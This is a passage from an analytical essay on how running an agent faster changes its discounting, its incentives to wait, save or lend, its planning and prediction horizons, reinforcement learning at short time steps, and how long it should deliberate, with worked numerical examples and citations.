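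A step discounter with a discount rate of 0.1 per subjective month values the wait at 20·exp(−0.1k). The table's last column shows a third agent, which does not discount but must sit idle during the month, when it could otherwise earn 0.5 per subjective month.

| k | Act now | Wait, step discounter | Wait, clock discounter | Wait, no discounting but idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 19.5 |
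| 5 | 10 | 12.1 | 18.1 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.4 | 18.1 | 15.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.7 | 18.1 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.001 | 18.1 | −30.0 |

The step discounter stops waiting at k = ln(2)/0.1, or about 6.9. Above that speed, it takes a gamble that fails half the time, although waiting a month would have ruled out the loss. The clock discounter waits at every speed. The third agent stops waiting above k = 20 even though it isn't impatient. It would wait at every speed if it could work during the month.

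All this assumes the information comes from outside. An agent that can work out the answer by computing gets it in a tenth of a month at k = 10, so waiting is still worth 18.1 to the step discounter and 19.8 to the clock discounter. Sandberg gives software testing as a case where both kinds of information matter. A faster system shows its internal bugs sooner, but bugs that depend on users or the surroundings take as long to appear as before. A fast step discounter would therefore test thoroughly for the bugs it can find by computing, and might release the program without waiting for the rest.

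Sandberg points out that early choices can remove later ones, especially if they use up a resource or release information, and that later choices are usually better informed. But waiting can also be dangerous. If a disaster has a chance q of destroying the project during the month, waiting is worth 20(1 − q) to an agent that does not discount, so it should wait only if q is below a half. For a risk such as war, q is the same at every speed, but if the danger comes from rivals who have also sped up, q may rise because they can do more in a month.

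Speed can also let an agent wait for more information before acting. Suppose a forecast is due at six in the evening and takes the original agent ten hours to compute, so it has to start at eight in the morning. At k = 10, the same agent can start at five in the afternoon and use nine more hours of observations. Sandberg's example is Japan's earthquake warning system, which became possible once detection, transmission and reaction were fast enough to stop trains before the shaking reached them. Without such a system, a railway could stop its trains in time only by acting on a prediction.

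Waiting sometimes helps even when the agent learns nothing in the meantime. Sandberg cites a 1999 argument by Gottbrath and colleagues that, while computers keep improving, the quickest way to finish a long computation may be to start it later on a better machine. Suppose the job takes five years on today's hardware and computers double in speed every two years. An agent that waits 1.6 years and then buys a new machine finishes after about 4.5 years. Waiting helps only if the job would take more than 1.44 doubling times on today's hardware, or 2.9 years here. An agent already running twice as fast would need only 2.5 years, so it should start at once.

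### The cost of standing idle

An agent can have a reason to save time even if it doesn't discount later rewards. Biologists who study how animals look for food often assume that an animal tries to maximise its long-run reward per hour. Under this aim, *reward-rate maximisation*, a late reward keeps its full value, but the time spent getting it can't be used for anything else.

Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, work out what a single pursuit is worth to such an agent. Suppose the pursuit pays r and takes a time t, and that between one offer of it and the next the agent spends a time t′ on other things and earns r′. If the agent always accepts, its overall rate of reward is

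g = (r + r′)/(t + t′)

and each pursuit is worth r − gt, the reward minus what the agent earns on average in that much time. It should accept if r/t is greater than r′/t′, which is the rate it would earn by always refusing.

In one of their illustrations, a pursuit yields a reward of 4 and takes 4 units of time, say seconds, and the agent otherwise earns 0.7 every 3 seconds. The agent earns 0.67 a second if it accepts the pursuit and 0.23 if it refuses, so it accepts. Now suppose the agent runs k times faster, its other earnings come from computation, and the pursuit consists of waiting for something outside it. It then earns the 0.7 every 3/k seconds, but the pursuit still takes 4 seconds. Above k = 4.3, it should refuse. At k = 10, it would earn 2.33 a second by refusing and only 1.09 by accepting. If the pursuit were also computation, both times would shrink by the same factor and the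 agent should still accept.

The agent's choices can look like discounting even though this calculation has no discount rate. Sutlief and colleagues show that a longer pursuit is worth less even to an agent that earns nothing elsewhere, because it delays the next round. They call this loss the *apportionment cost* of time. When r′ is zero, the pursuit is worth r/(1 + t/t′), which is the hyperbolic formula with a steepness of 1/t′. If a speed-up shortens t′ by a factor of k, the curve becomes k times steeper in clock time. An observer might conclude that the agent discounts hyperbolically and measures delay in its own steps.

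The choice between 100 now and 150 in a day shows how to tell the two apart. Suppose an agent that does not discount could earn 10 per subjective day at other work, but must stand idle to get the 150. It gains 50 by waiting but gives up 10k in earnings, so it takes the 100 when k is above 5. The step discounter switched to the 100 at about k = 4.05. At k = 10 both agents take the 100, for different reasons. If the owner lets them work during the wait, the agent that does not discount chooses the 150, while the step discounter still takes the 100.

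Sandberg describes the same effect as a rise in the "alternative cost of time". A faster agent can do more in each interval, so it loses more by wasting one, and it may be rational to switch tasks often. Speed also makes shorter delays worth using. A message's round trip across the internet is too short for a person to use, but at k = 1,000 it is long enough to work on another task.

How quickly the opportunity cost of waiting rises with speed depends on how much other work there is. As Sandberg notes, doing more of something produces proportionally more value only if the extra supply does not lower its price. According to a post on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, research progress seems to grow roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, and doubling their speed would not come close to doubling useful innovation. If the value of an agent's other work grew with the square root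 of k, a hundredfold speed-up would raise the opportunity cost of an idle month only tenfold. An agent whose owner gives it two hours of work a day would finish in 72 seconds at k = 100 and could then wait until the next day without losing anything.

Discoveries are worth less to a fast agent than they might seem. Sandberg uses Bostrom's idea that a discovery's value is the value of having the solution earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. Suppose a solution is worth 10 a day and someone else would find it in 100 days. An agent that finds it by computing for 50 days gains 500. At k = 2 it gains 750, and it can't gain more than 1,000 at any speed.

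Now suppose a second problem of the same value needs a field trial that takes 50 days however fast the agent runs. If the agent can do only one thing at a time, a speed-up is a reason to do the computation first. Sandberg expects faster computing to shift priorities in this way, towards problems that computing can solve. But if the trial needs little attention, the agent should start it at once and compute while it runs. At k = 10 it then gains 950 from the computation and 500 from the trial, a total of 1,450, compared with 1,400 if it starts the trial after the five days of computing. So a high opportunity cost of time is a reason to avoid slow projects that need constant attention and to start slow projects that don't as early as possible.

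### Cannell's case against expansion

The settlement of other stars is an extreme example of a slow project. Cannell's argument that fast minds would not attempt it has four steps:

1. Electronic minds could run about a million times faster than brains, but light would not speed up with them.
2. The resources for an expedition would bring a better return at home, if spent on denser and faster computers.
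3. Each further gain in speed raises the opportunity cost of expansion in proportion.
4. This may never change, so civilisations grow inwards and not outwards.

Cannell suggested that this might help explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations in such a large universe.

The third step seems to be the weak one. An expedition uses materials, energy and some design work, but everyone at home can keep working after the launch. It gives up what the same resources would have produced at home. Suppose a tonne of computers produced value at a rate of v per year before the speed-up, and now produces vk because it does k times as much thinking. Sending away M tonnes gives up Mvk a year from then on. If the expedition builds N tonnes of computers at its destination, they eventually produce Nvk a year. The speed-up multiplies the loss by k, as Cannell says,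 but it also multiplies the return by k.

Growth at home, which that calculation leaves out, strengthens the argument. Suppose the home economy doubles every month, as Hanson expects an economy of ems to do. The fastest possible trip to the nearest star takes 4.2 years, or about 50 doublings, so the expedition would have to return more than 10¹⁵ times its cost. That is not obviously impossible, since a thousand-tonne ship that turned an Earth-mass planet into computers would multiply its own mass by 6 × 10¹⁸. But at a tenth of the speed of light, the trip would take about 500 doublings, and no destination could give a return of 10¹⁵² times the cost.

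The home economy could not grow that much either, at least in material terms. Doubling a single atom 266 times gives about 10⁸⁰ atoms, roughly the number in the observable universe. One commenter on Cannell's essay similarly argued that civilisations cannot expand inwards very far because a small space can hold only so much data. Sandberg puts the likely limit for molecular systems at about one bit per atom. Once growth at home slows, the reason to stay disappears, so the argument supports delaying expansion rather than never expanding.

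Hanson agrees with Cannell about the direction of the effect. Even transport across a city would seem very slow to an em running at a thousand times human speed, and he expects this to encourage local production and greatly discourage space travel. Sandberg adds that fast change brings more uncertainty and faster discounting, so projects such as infrastructure and planetary settlement lie beyond the discount horizon, the delay after which rewards carry little weight. Funding, technology and specifications also keep changing during such projects, which makes them less likely to be finished.

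Several commenters replied that a fast mind could sleep through the delay, and one said they would rather switch off for a few milliseconds than watch a bullet cross a room. But sleeping does not recover the return that the materials could have earned during the delay. Sandberg cites a rule from economist Paul Krugman's theory of interstellar trade that goods in transit must earn the same rate of interest as goods at home. A cargo's owner should compare its return with that of a bank deposit over the same calendar period, no matter how long the crew slept.

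An AI that only wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would not mind the wait, which is a good reply to any version of the argument that relies on impatience. But even an agent that doesn't discount the future has to consider what else it could do with the resources a launch would use. If investing them at home for ten years would let it send more and faster ships, it should delay the launch, possibly for longer than an impatient agent would.

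Even if a few determined expanders would end up with the stars, expansion may not be the best strategy for a particular agent. Each agent also has its own reason to expand, because a second settlement would protect it against a disaster at home, such as a supernova. Running the agent faster does not change the yearly risk of such a disaster.

### Interest per subjective year

The same question of returns comes up whenever a fast agent saves. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that an economy of ems might double in size roughly every month, compared with every 15 years today, and that a typical em might run at about 1,000 times human speed. One calendar month would then contain 1,000 subjective months, or 83.3 subjective years. If the economy doubles in that time, its growth per subjective year is

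2^(1/83.3) − 1 ≈ 0.0084

or 0.84%. Doubling every 15 years works out at 4.7% a year. The em economy grows 180 times faster than today's by the clock, but a typical em would see it grow less than a fifth as fast as people see theirs grow now.

| Speed | Subjective time for the economy to double | Growth per subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1 month | 4,096-fold |
| 180 times | 15 years | 4.7% |
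| 1,000 times | 83 years | 0.84% |
| 1,000,000 times | 83,000 years | 0.0008% |

Monthly doubling is a disputed assumption. A critic at Econlib (2016) called it an extraordinary claim and said Hanson lacked the extraordinary evidence it would need. Hanson bases it on how long factories take to produce their own mass in new equipment and on how growth rates have risen from one historical era to the next. He does not base it on the speed of ems, which he thinks should not increase growth much.

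Growth per subjective year may still be low if the economy doesn't double every month. Hanson argues on his blog that ems would typically run fast enough to fit a career of a subjective century or more into one doubling of the economy, so that what they learned early would stay relevant. If a doubling takes a subjective century, growth is about 0.7% per subjective year, whether that century lasts a month or a decade in objective time. Ems might choose their speeds for other reasons, though.

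If savings grow at the same rate as the economy, 100 saved for 50 subjective years becomes about 150 for an em at 1,000 times human speed, compared with about 1,000 for a person today. A step discounter with a rate of 1% per subjective year would save at low speeds but stop at k ≈ 830, where growth per subjective year falls below 1%. A clock discounter with a rate of 1% per calendar year would save at any speed.

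An em that wants to be rich later does better to save and then slow down or pause. A pause of ten months multiplies its savings about a thousandfold and costs almost nothing in storage. The em may not give up much in wages either. Hanson expects competition to push wages down to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting services, so an em would have little left over from each subjective year of work. However, its skills may be out of date when it returns, and its investments may not survive. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two, and he thinks the instability of em civilisation would limit the lifespan of ems who retire to slow speeds.

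Interest rates can differ from the growth rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explain that the real (after-inflation) interest rate rises with expected growth and with how heavily people discount the future, since both make people less willing to save. If most savers were ems that discounted by steps at 1% per subjective year, they would want at least that much interest. At 1,000 times human speed, that rate compounds to a 22,000-fold return in a calendar year. Anyone patient enough to lend at that rate would own a growing share of an economy that grew only 4,096-fold, and their extra lending should push the rate back down.

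### Lending between fast and slow minds

A participant in the forum discussion of cryonics reached a similar conclusion. If minds discount by subjective time, slow minds will be more willing to lend at interest rates set in calendar time and fast minds more willing to borrow, so fast minds will end up in debt to slow ones. The participant thought the fast minds could afford the payments because they would also earn more, and that biological humans, unable to compete with them intellectually, would live on the interest.

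Suppose two minds both discount at 5% per subjective year, one running at human speed and the other at 1,000 times human speed. A day lasts 2.7 subjective years for the fast mind, so it would repay up to 114.7 tomorrow for a loan of 100 today. The slow mind would make that loan for any repayment above 100.014. Almost any repayment between those two amounts leaves both better off.

If both discount the future at the same rate in clock time, this reason for lending disappears. The fast mind may still want to borrow to invest, since it can turn rented processor time into finished work within the day. But this is less likely to be profitable in Hanson's scenario, where a fast em's wages barely cover its hardware and leave little to pay interest. The forum participant's assumption that fast minds would earn plenty seems to fit a world where fast minds are scarce.

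In a passage quoted by Econlib (2016), Hanson nevertheless describes humans as mostly enjoying a comfortable retirement on their investments in the em economy. Their income would not depend on whether ems are impatient. When commenters on one of his talks asked why ems would keep honouring such investments, another commenter gave Hanson's answer. Workers today could rob retired people of their savings, but they don't, because "everyone who is not retired" is not a group that acts together.

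Another participant in the cryonics discussion doubted that minds at very different speeds would lend to each other directly, because the slow lender could not keep track of which borrowers were reliable and the fast borrower would not have the patience for the lender's deliberations. If a person checked on a loan once a month, a borrower running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 83 years between checks. The participant suggested that layers of intermediaries might pass money between the speeds. Hanson expects em speeds to form clusters, each about eight times faster than the one below, so three or four layers would connect a human saver to a typical em. At each layer, the borrower would experience about eight months for every month its lender experienced.

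## How far ahead a faster agent plans and learns

An agent may value a reward next month and still be unable to plan for it. Its *discount horizon* is how far ahead rewards still carry much weight, its *look-ahead* is the number of future steps its planning procedure examines, and its *prediction horizon* is how far ahead it can predict the world better than by guessing. These three are easy to confuse in an agent that always runs at one speed, but a speed-up affects them differently. Programmers usually set the discount horizon and look-ahead in steps, so both cover less time when the agent takes more steps per second. The prediction horizon stays the same in seconds because it depends on the world.

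### Three horizons in steps and seconds

A discount factor γ gives a discount horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps, or 10 seconds for an agent that takes a step every 0.1 seconds. If the same agent runs 100 times faster with the same γ, its 100 steps last only 0.1 seconds. To keep a 10-second horizon, it needs 10,000 steps, which requires a γ of about 0.9999. The exact conversion for clock discounting is to raise the original γ to the power 1/k, where k is the speedup. Small errors in the new γ matter, since 0.999 would give a horizon of only one second.

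A fixed number of planning steps also covers less time when the agent runs faster. A planner that examines 1,000 steps plans 100 seconds ahead at the original speed, but only one second ahead at k = 100. The faster planner can cover 100 seconds again by planning in chunks, with each of its 1,000 planned actions held for 100 steps.

Chunks also reduce the number of possible plans. Suppose the agent has two actions and compares every possible sequence for the next second. At ten steps a second there are 2¹⁰ sequences, or 1,024. At a thousand steps a second there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰¹, but in chunks of 100 steps there are 1,024 again. An agent that plans in chunks can still act in single steps. If it has enough computing time, it can carry out the first thousandth of a second of its plan, look at the world and plan again. The plan loses some detail, because it can't include two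 quick movements within one chunk. A planner can limit this loss by using single steps for the near future and longer chunks for later. At a thousand steps a second, a plan made of 100 single steps, 100 chunks of ten steps and 100 chunks of a hundred covers 11.1 seconds with 300 choices.

How far ahead an agent can predict depends on how quickly its errors grow. Suppose it knows an object's position to within a centimetre, the error doubles every two seconds, and a prediction is useless once the error reaches a metre. The error grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 doublings, so the agent can predict about 13 seconds ahead. Running the agent 100 times faster gives it about 13,000 steps in those 13 seconds instead of 130, but doesn't let it predict any further ahead. Sensors that halve the initial error add only two seconds. If the object is another agent that has also sped up, the first agent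 may not be able to predict as far ahead.

| Horizon | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount horizon with γ = 0.99 | 10 s | 1 s | 0.1 s |
| Discount horizon with γ rescaled to 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Look-ahead of 1,000 steps | 100 s | 10 s | 1 s |
| Look-ahead of 1,000 chunks, each k steps long | 100 s | 100 s | 100 s |
| Span of prediction | 13 s | 13 s | 13 s |

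The shortest of the three limits how far ahead the agent can usefully plan. Here that is the discount horizon in every column, unless the designer rescales γ but not the look-ahead at k = 100, in which case the look-ahead limits the agent to one second. If a fast agent ignores an event a minute away, that alone doesn't show whether the agent is impatient, has a short look-ahead or has found the event unpredictable.

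### Reward per step and reward per second

Rescaling γ is not enough if the agent earns a reward at every step. Suppose an agent gets 1 for each step it holds a position, or a single payment of 500 for leaving. With γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, so it should leave. At k = 100 with γ rescaled to 0.9999, staying is worth about 10,000, so it should stay. To restore the original choice, the designer must also divide the reward per step by 100, but not the 500, which the agent receives only once. If the designer changes nothing, staying is still worth 100 and the agent still leaves, so rescaling only γ is worse here than leaving both γ and the reward per step unchanged.

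Łyskawa and Wawrzyński (2021), in *ACERAC*, made both corrections when they trained simulated robots with steps 3 and 10 times shorter than usual. They raised γ from 0.99 to 0.99^(1/3) or 0.99^(1/10), and divided the rewards by 3 or 10. They note that common simulated tasks run at 20 to 60 steps a second, while controllers for real robots typically run at 200 to 500, so corrections of this size come up in practice.

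De Asis and Sutton (2024) point out in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* that a smaller mismatch remains even after both corrections. The usual formula gives the first reward full weight, although the agent receives it only at the end of the first step. If γ is the discount factor per second and the step lasts Δ seconds, the weight should be γ^Δ. The mistake changes no choice when all steps have the same length, because it multiplies every total by the same constant, but it doesn't cancel when step lengths vary. With γ = 0.25 per second, a reward at the end of a 40-millisecond first step should have a weight of 0.95, and one at the end of a one-second stall should have a weight of 0.25, but the usual formula gives both a weight of 1.

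De Asis and Sutton tested their correction on a simulated servo motor that had to reach a target. They aimed for steps of 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds, added random variation, and gave each step a 1% chance of lasting about a second. Once they had tuned both learners and allowed for the corrected one's smaller effective learning rate, it never did worse than the standard one over 100 runs of 25 simulated minutes, and it sometimes did significantly better. Its advantage grew with longer steps. The correction should therefore matter little to an agent that is always fast, but it could matter to one whose processor sometimes stalls, since a one-second stall is as long as 2,500 steps of 0.4 milliseconds.

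### Copying a slower agent

If an agent discounts by the clock, running it faster can't lower its best achievable score, because it can always copy its slower self. Suppose the slow agent chooses an action every 0.1 seconds and the fast one every 0.001 seconds. The fast agent can observe the world when the slow one would, choose the same action and repeat it for 100 steps. The same actions then produce the same rewards at the same times, and clock discounting gives those rewards the same weights, so the fast agent gets the same score as the slow one.

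A fast agent can copy a slow one by repeating each action only if repeating the action has the same effect as holding it. This is true of pressing a pedal but not of buying a share. To copy a share purchase at k = 100, the fast agent needs the option of doing nothing for the other 99 steps. Exact copying also requires k to be a whole number. If the slow agent acts once a second and the fast one runs at k = 1.5, the fast agent can act after 0.67 and 1.33 seconds but not after exactly one.

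Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues (2020), in *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, call repeating an action *persistence*. An agent that holds every action for four steps in effect runs at a quarter of its speed. The paper proves that holding actions this way can never raise the value of the best policy, and notes that a full-speed agent needs to remember its last action and count its steps to copy the slower one. Usually it doesn't need to copy, because if it can observe the full state of the world, some policy without a memory or a counter scores at least as well. Sabbioni, Al Daire and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Updating All Persistence Values in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that letting an agent choose how long to hold each action doesn't raise the best achievable score either, since an agent that chooses at every step can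 always choose the same action again.

The gain from extra speed may be small. Metelli and colleagues derive an upper limit on what an agent loses by holding its actions. The limit is low if the world changes little from one step to the next and the policy chooses similar actions in similar situations, because an action that is good now will still be nearly right a moment later. Jia, Ouyang and Zhang (2025), in *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that draws an action at random at regular intervals and holds it in between. They show that, in a sufficiently smooth system, its expected reward differs from the continuous-time ideal by an amount roughly proportional to the interval. A tenfold speed-up removes about 90% of the difference, and a second tenfold speed-up removes only about another 9% of the original difference.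 If the loss from slow control shrinks in the same way, most of the benefit comes from the first few multiples of speed.

The copying argument fails for a step discounter. If the agent is choosing between 100 now and 150 in a day, running it ten times faster lowers the value of its best option from 135.7 to 100, even though it still has all the same options.

A cost per step can also make a faster agent worse off. Suppose the slow agent takes ten steps a second, earns 5 a second and pays 0.1 per step, which leaves 4 a second. A copy running ten times faster still earns 5 but pays 10, so it loses 5 a second. It avoids the loss only if it can skip the steps in which it repeats an action, for example by pausing its processor. A fee per trade would not have this effect, because a faster copy of a slow trader makes no more trades than the original.

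The argument also doesn't cover how the agent finds a good policy. An agent that has to learn from experience may end up with a worse policy at high speed, even though a better one exists.

### Why short steps hide the effect of an action

Many learning programs estimate *action values*. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action for one step and then goes back to its usual policy. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. As steps get shorter, each action lasts less time, so the choice of action makes less difference to the total.

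*Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of this. An agent controls a point on a line for a period that can be taken as 10 seconds. One action freezes the point, and the other lets it drift upwards at 10 units a second with random jitter. The agent earns reward at a rate equal to the point's position. Suppose the agent usually freezes the point. Letting it drift for one step of h seconds raises it by 10h on average, and the agent benefits from the higher position for nearly 10 seconds. The *action gap*, or difference in value between the two actions, is therefore about 100h. This is 10 with steps of 0.1 seconds, and 0.1 at k = 100, where steps last 0.001 seconds.

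An agent that knew the exact values would still choose to let the point drift, but a learner has to estimate them from totals that include everything else that happens. Suppose that chance events later in the episode give these totals a typical spread of 20. Averaging 100 totals for each action reduces the error in each average to 2, enough to detect a gap of 10. To detect a gap of 0.1 equally reliably, the agent has to reduce the error to 0.02, which takes a million totals, or k² = 10,000 times as many. The faster agent takes only 100 times as many steps per second, so even if every step supplied an independent total, learning would take 100 times as long by the clock. It would probably take longer, because neighbouring steps share most of their future.

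Even without randomness, a neural network that predicts action values might be wrong by 1. That error hardly matters when two actions differ in value by 10, but it can easily reverse their ranking when they differ by 0.1. Wiltzer and colleagues credit Baird with showing in the 1990s that noise and approximation errors can hide the differences between action values when steps are short. They also cite Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, who found in 2019 that popular programs that predict action values with deep neural networks performed inconsistently and often poorly when steps were short.

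Baird's remedy was to estimate how much better or worse an action is than following the usual policy, and divide the difference by the length of the step. In the example, this *rescaled advantage* of letting the point drift is 100 at every speed. Tallec and his colleagues built a deep-learning version and reported that it worked over a wide range of step lengths.

Dividing by the step length also magnifies the noise. If the jitter typically moves the point by 1 unit in a second, it moves the point by √h units in h seconds, which changes the total reward by about 10√h. Dividing by h makes the noise 10/√h, or about 32 with steps of 0.1 seconds and 316 with steps of 0.001 seconds, compared with an advantage of 100. In the simulations by Wiltzer and colleagues, estimates of this advantage fluctuated widely, so they consider the whole range of possible totals, not just the average. An action's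 effect on this range shrinks only in proportion to √h, so at k = 100 it falls tenfold while its effect on the average falls a hundredfold. Dividing by √h instead keeps the spread constant, but the difference in averages still shrinks, though more slowly.

In tests on simulated option trading, using price models based on ten stocks and ten training runs for each, the √h method earned more than its four competitors at all but the two lowest decision frequencies, where it came close to the best. At 35 decisions a second, a standard program had difficulty distinguishing the two actions available at the start, although one of them ended the episode at once and earned nothing. The √h method ranked them correctly. So a remedy for short steps has to account for noise as well as the size of the gap.

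Speed also makes random exploration less effective. If a robot moves at one metre a second and picks left or right at random every 0.1 seconds, it typically ends up about a metre from its starting point after 10 seconds. At k = 100, it takes 10,000 steps of a millimetre in the same time, most of which cancel out, and ends up about 10 centimetres away. It may never find a reward on the other side of the room. Łyskawa and Wawrzyński add that rapid random changes can shake and damage real machines. Their program makes each random action similar to the one before, so that the robot tries a movement for long enough to learn its effect.

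### Learning with longer actions

Holding each action for longer makes its effect easier to detect but makes control less precise. Metelli and colleagues measured this trade-off on eight simulated control tasks. They recorded experience at the shortest time step and used the same data to train programs that held each action for between 1 and 64 steps. The table gives average scores over 20 runs on four of the tasks, where higher is better.

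| Task | 1 step | 4 steps | 8 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 169.9 | 239.5 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Land a spacecraft | −165.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −121.2 |
| Swing up a pendulum | −116.7 | −153.8 | −283.1 | −377.2 |
| Walk on two legs | 61.6 | 62.7 | 80.8 | 97.2 |

Choosing an action at every step rarely gave the best results, even though the best policy that can do so is at least as good as any policy that holds each action for several steps. On the pole-balancing task, holding each action for four steps improved the score by 41%, but holding it for eight left the program unable to balance the pole.

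How often the learner should act also depended on how much data it had. In a trading task based on real market prices, programs that learned from 10, 30 or 50 recorded episodes did better if they held each action for two, four or eight steps than if they acted at every step. With larger datasets, acting at every step was best. Metelli and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that a policy learned with long holds sometimes scores better when the agent carries it out with shorter ones. They suggest that an agent could learn a fairly good policy at a low frequency and then refine it at a higher one. A fast agent could do this without slowing its processor, by holding each action for longer at first.

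Sabbioni and colleagues let the agent choose both an action and its duration, and used each stretch of experience to improve its estimates for every duration. In tests on six Atari games, with five runs of each, this agent learned faster than a standard one in every game except *Seaquest*. It did worse there, probably because committing to a shot kept the player still for too long. When they stopped sharing experience between durations, the agent did worse in all six games, so longer actions alone can't explain the gains.

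Shorter steps can also lead to better results. Łyskawa and Wawrzyński trained five algorithms on four simulated walking and hopping robots at three step lengths, with five runs per combination. Every run covered the same amount of simulated time and used the same number of updates to the learned model, whatever the step length. Their own algorithm was the best or joint best in 8 of the 12 combinations of robot and step length. With the shortest steps, three of the four robots reached unusually high scores under at least one algorithm, and the researchers suggest that these robots need faster reactions than longer steps allow. Since they tuned each algorithm separately for every robot and step length, the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone speeds up one fixed learning rule. A continuous-action version of the algorithm by Tallec and his co-authors performed poorly in these tests,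 despite being designed for short steps.

The two-legged walker seems to benefit from longer steps in one set of experiments and shorter steps in the other. The simulators, learning methods and original step lengths differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that no single speed is best for learning a given task.

### Learning that does not slow down

The losses from short steps are not inevitable. Suppose an agent wants to learn the average rate at which something drifts. In each step of h seconds it sees a change equal to the drift times h, plus noise of size σ√h. After n steps, the error in its estimate is about

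σ/√(nh)

Since nh is the total wall-clock time, the error doesn't depend on the agent's speed. With σ = 1, watching for 100 seconds gives an error of 0.1 whether the agent takes 1,000 steps or 100,000. A faster agent therefore needs the same wall-clock time to learn the drift, but that time is k times as many subjective seconds. The earlier calculation gave a worse result because the noise came from the rest of the episode, so it did not shrink with the step.

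How much speed helps also depends on what the agent wants to learn. The error in its estimate of the noise's variance falls with the number of observations, from about 4.5% after 1,000 steps to 0.45% after 100,000. A fast agent can therefore learn quickly how unpredictable a process is, but it still has to wait to find out which way the process is heading.

*Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (Blanchet, Hao and Xu, 2026) proves that, under similar conditions, an agent can learn with a guaranteed limit on its regret that does not grow as its steps get shorter. *Regret* is the total reward an agent loses over many episodes because it does not yet know the best policy. An earlier guarantee grew with the fourth power of the number of steps in an episode. At k = 100, an episode that lasts just as long by the clock has 100 times as many steps, so the earlier guarantee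 would allow 100 million times as much regret.

Their argument follows what happens to an estimation error. After n episodes, the error in how the agent thinks its action affects the total is proportional to h/√n. Near the best action, small mistakes cost little, because the loss grows with the square of the error. Squaring the error and dividing by h, which measures how sharply the total falls away from its peak, gives a loss of about h/n per step. An episode of T seconds has T/h steps, so the loss per episode is about T/n and h cancels out. Adding this up over N episodes gives

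T(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

The sum in brackets grows ever more slowly, from about 7.5 after 1,000 episodes to 14.4 after a million. The guarantee for the paper's proposed learning program grows slightly faster with the number of episodes but still doesn't depend on the step length.

These results require a smooth world with a particular kind of noise, and the full guarantee for their program also requires the drift to depend linearly on unknown quantities. They measure performance against the best policy available at each step length, so they don't show that a faster agent earns more than a slower one. The guarantee can also weaken exponentially with the length of the episode in seconds, and Blanchet and colleagues prove that no guarantee covering all the cases they consider can avoid this. Shorter steps may also require more computation, but an agent running k times faster can do it in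 the same wall-clock time if the work grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

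## How long to think before acting

A faster agent also has to decide how much of its extra computation to use on each choice. Thinking for longer usually improves a decision, but the world changes in the meantime, and a good decision may be of little use if it comes late. A speed-up shortens each step of thought but doesn't make the problem easier. In the simplest case, the agent should take more steps to make each decision but still act sooner in clock time.

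### More steps in fewer seconds

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose an agent notices that a share is too cheap and works out how many to buy. After n steps of thought, the quality of its decision is 1 − exp(−n/c), where a larger c means a harder problem. Quality starts at zero, reaches 0.63 after c steps and approaches 1 after several times that many. Meanwhile other traders notice the same share, so the available profit shrinks at a rate L per second. Each step takes d seconds at the original speed and d/k seconds after a speed-up. If the agent acts after n steps, it earns this fraction of the original profit:

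(1 − exp(−n/c))·exp(−Lnd/k)

The agent should keep thinking as long as another step raises the first factor by a larger proportion than it lowers the second. The derivative is zero where

exp(−n/c)/c = (Ld/k)·(1 − exp(−n/c))

Dividing both sides by exp(−n/c) and rearranging gives exp(n/c) = 1 + k/(cLd), so the best number of steps is

n = c·ln(1 + k/(cLd))

The table uses c = 100 steps, d = 0.1 seconds and L = 0.1 per second.

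| k | Best number of steps | Thinking time | Quality of decision | Profit still available | Fraction earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.5 s | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 69 | 6.9 s | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 240 | 2.4 s | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 462 | 0.46 s | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 691 | 0.07 s | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.992 |

At k = 100 the agent takes nearly seven times as many steps as at k = 1, but finishes in a fifteenth of the time by an outside clock. For any positive values of c, d and L, the best number of steps rises with k and the thinking time falls. Even a very slow agent should never think for longer than 1/L, which is 10 seconds here.

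An agent that keeps its old stopping rule wastes much of the speed-up. At k = 100, the best rule earns 0.95, while the old rule earns 0.50 whether it is set in steps or in seconds. If the agent always stops after 69 steps, it acts almost at once on a decision of quality 0.5. An agent that always thinks for 6.9 seconds makes a nearly perfect decision, but half the profit has gone by then.

This result depends on how delay reduces the payoff. If the other traders speed up by the same factor, L also grows by a factor of k, and the agent should go back to 69 steps. If the full profit is available until the market closes in 10 seconds, the agent can think until the last moment at any speed, so a speed-up adds steps but saves no time. If the agent is looking for a proof that takes exactly 1,000 steps, it needs all 1,000 at any speed, but finishes sooner when it runs faster.

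The agent's own discounting can also limit how long it should think. A clock discounter adds its discount rate to L, which changes the numbers but not the pattern. A step discounter loses value with every step, however short the step is. With γ = 0.99 and the other numbers unchanged, a step discounter should think for 40 steps at k = 1, 69 at k = 100, and no more than 69 at any speed. It therefore uses nearly all of a large speed-up to act sooner rather than to decide better.

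### What a computation is worth

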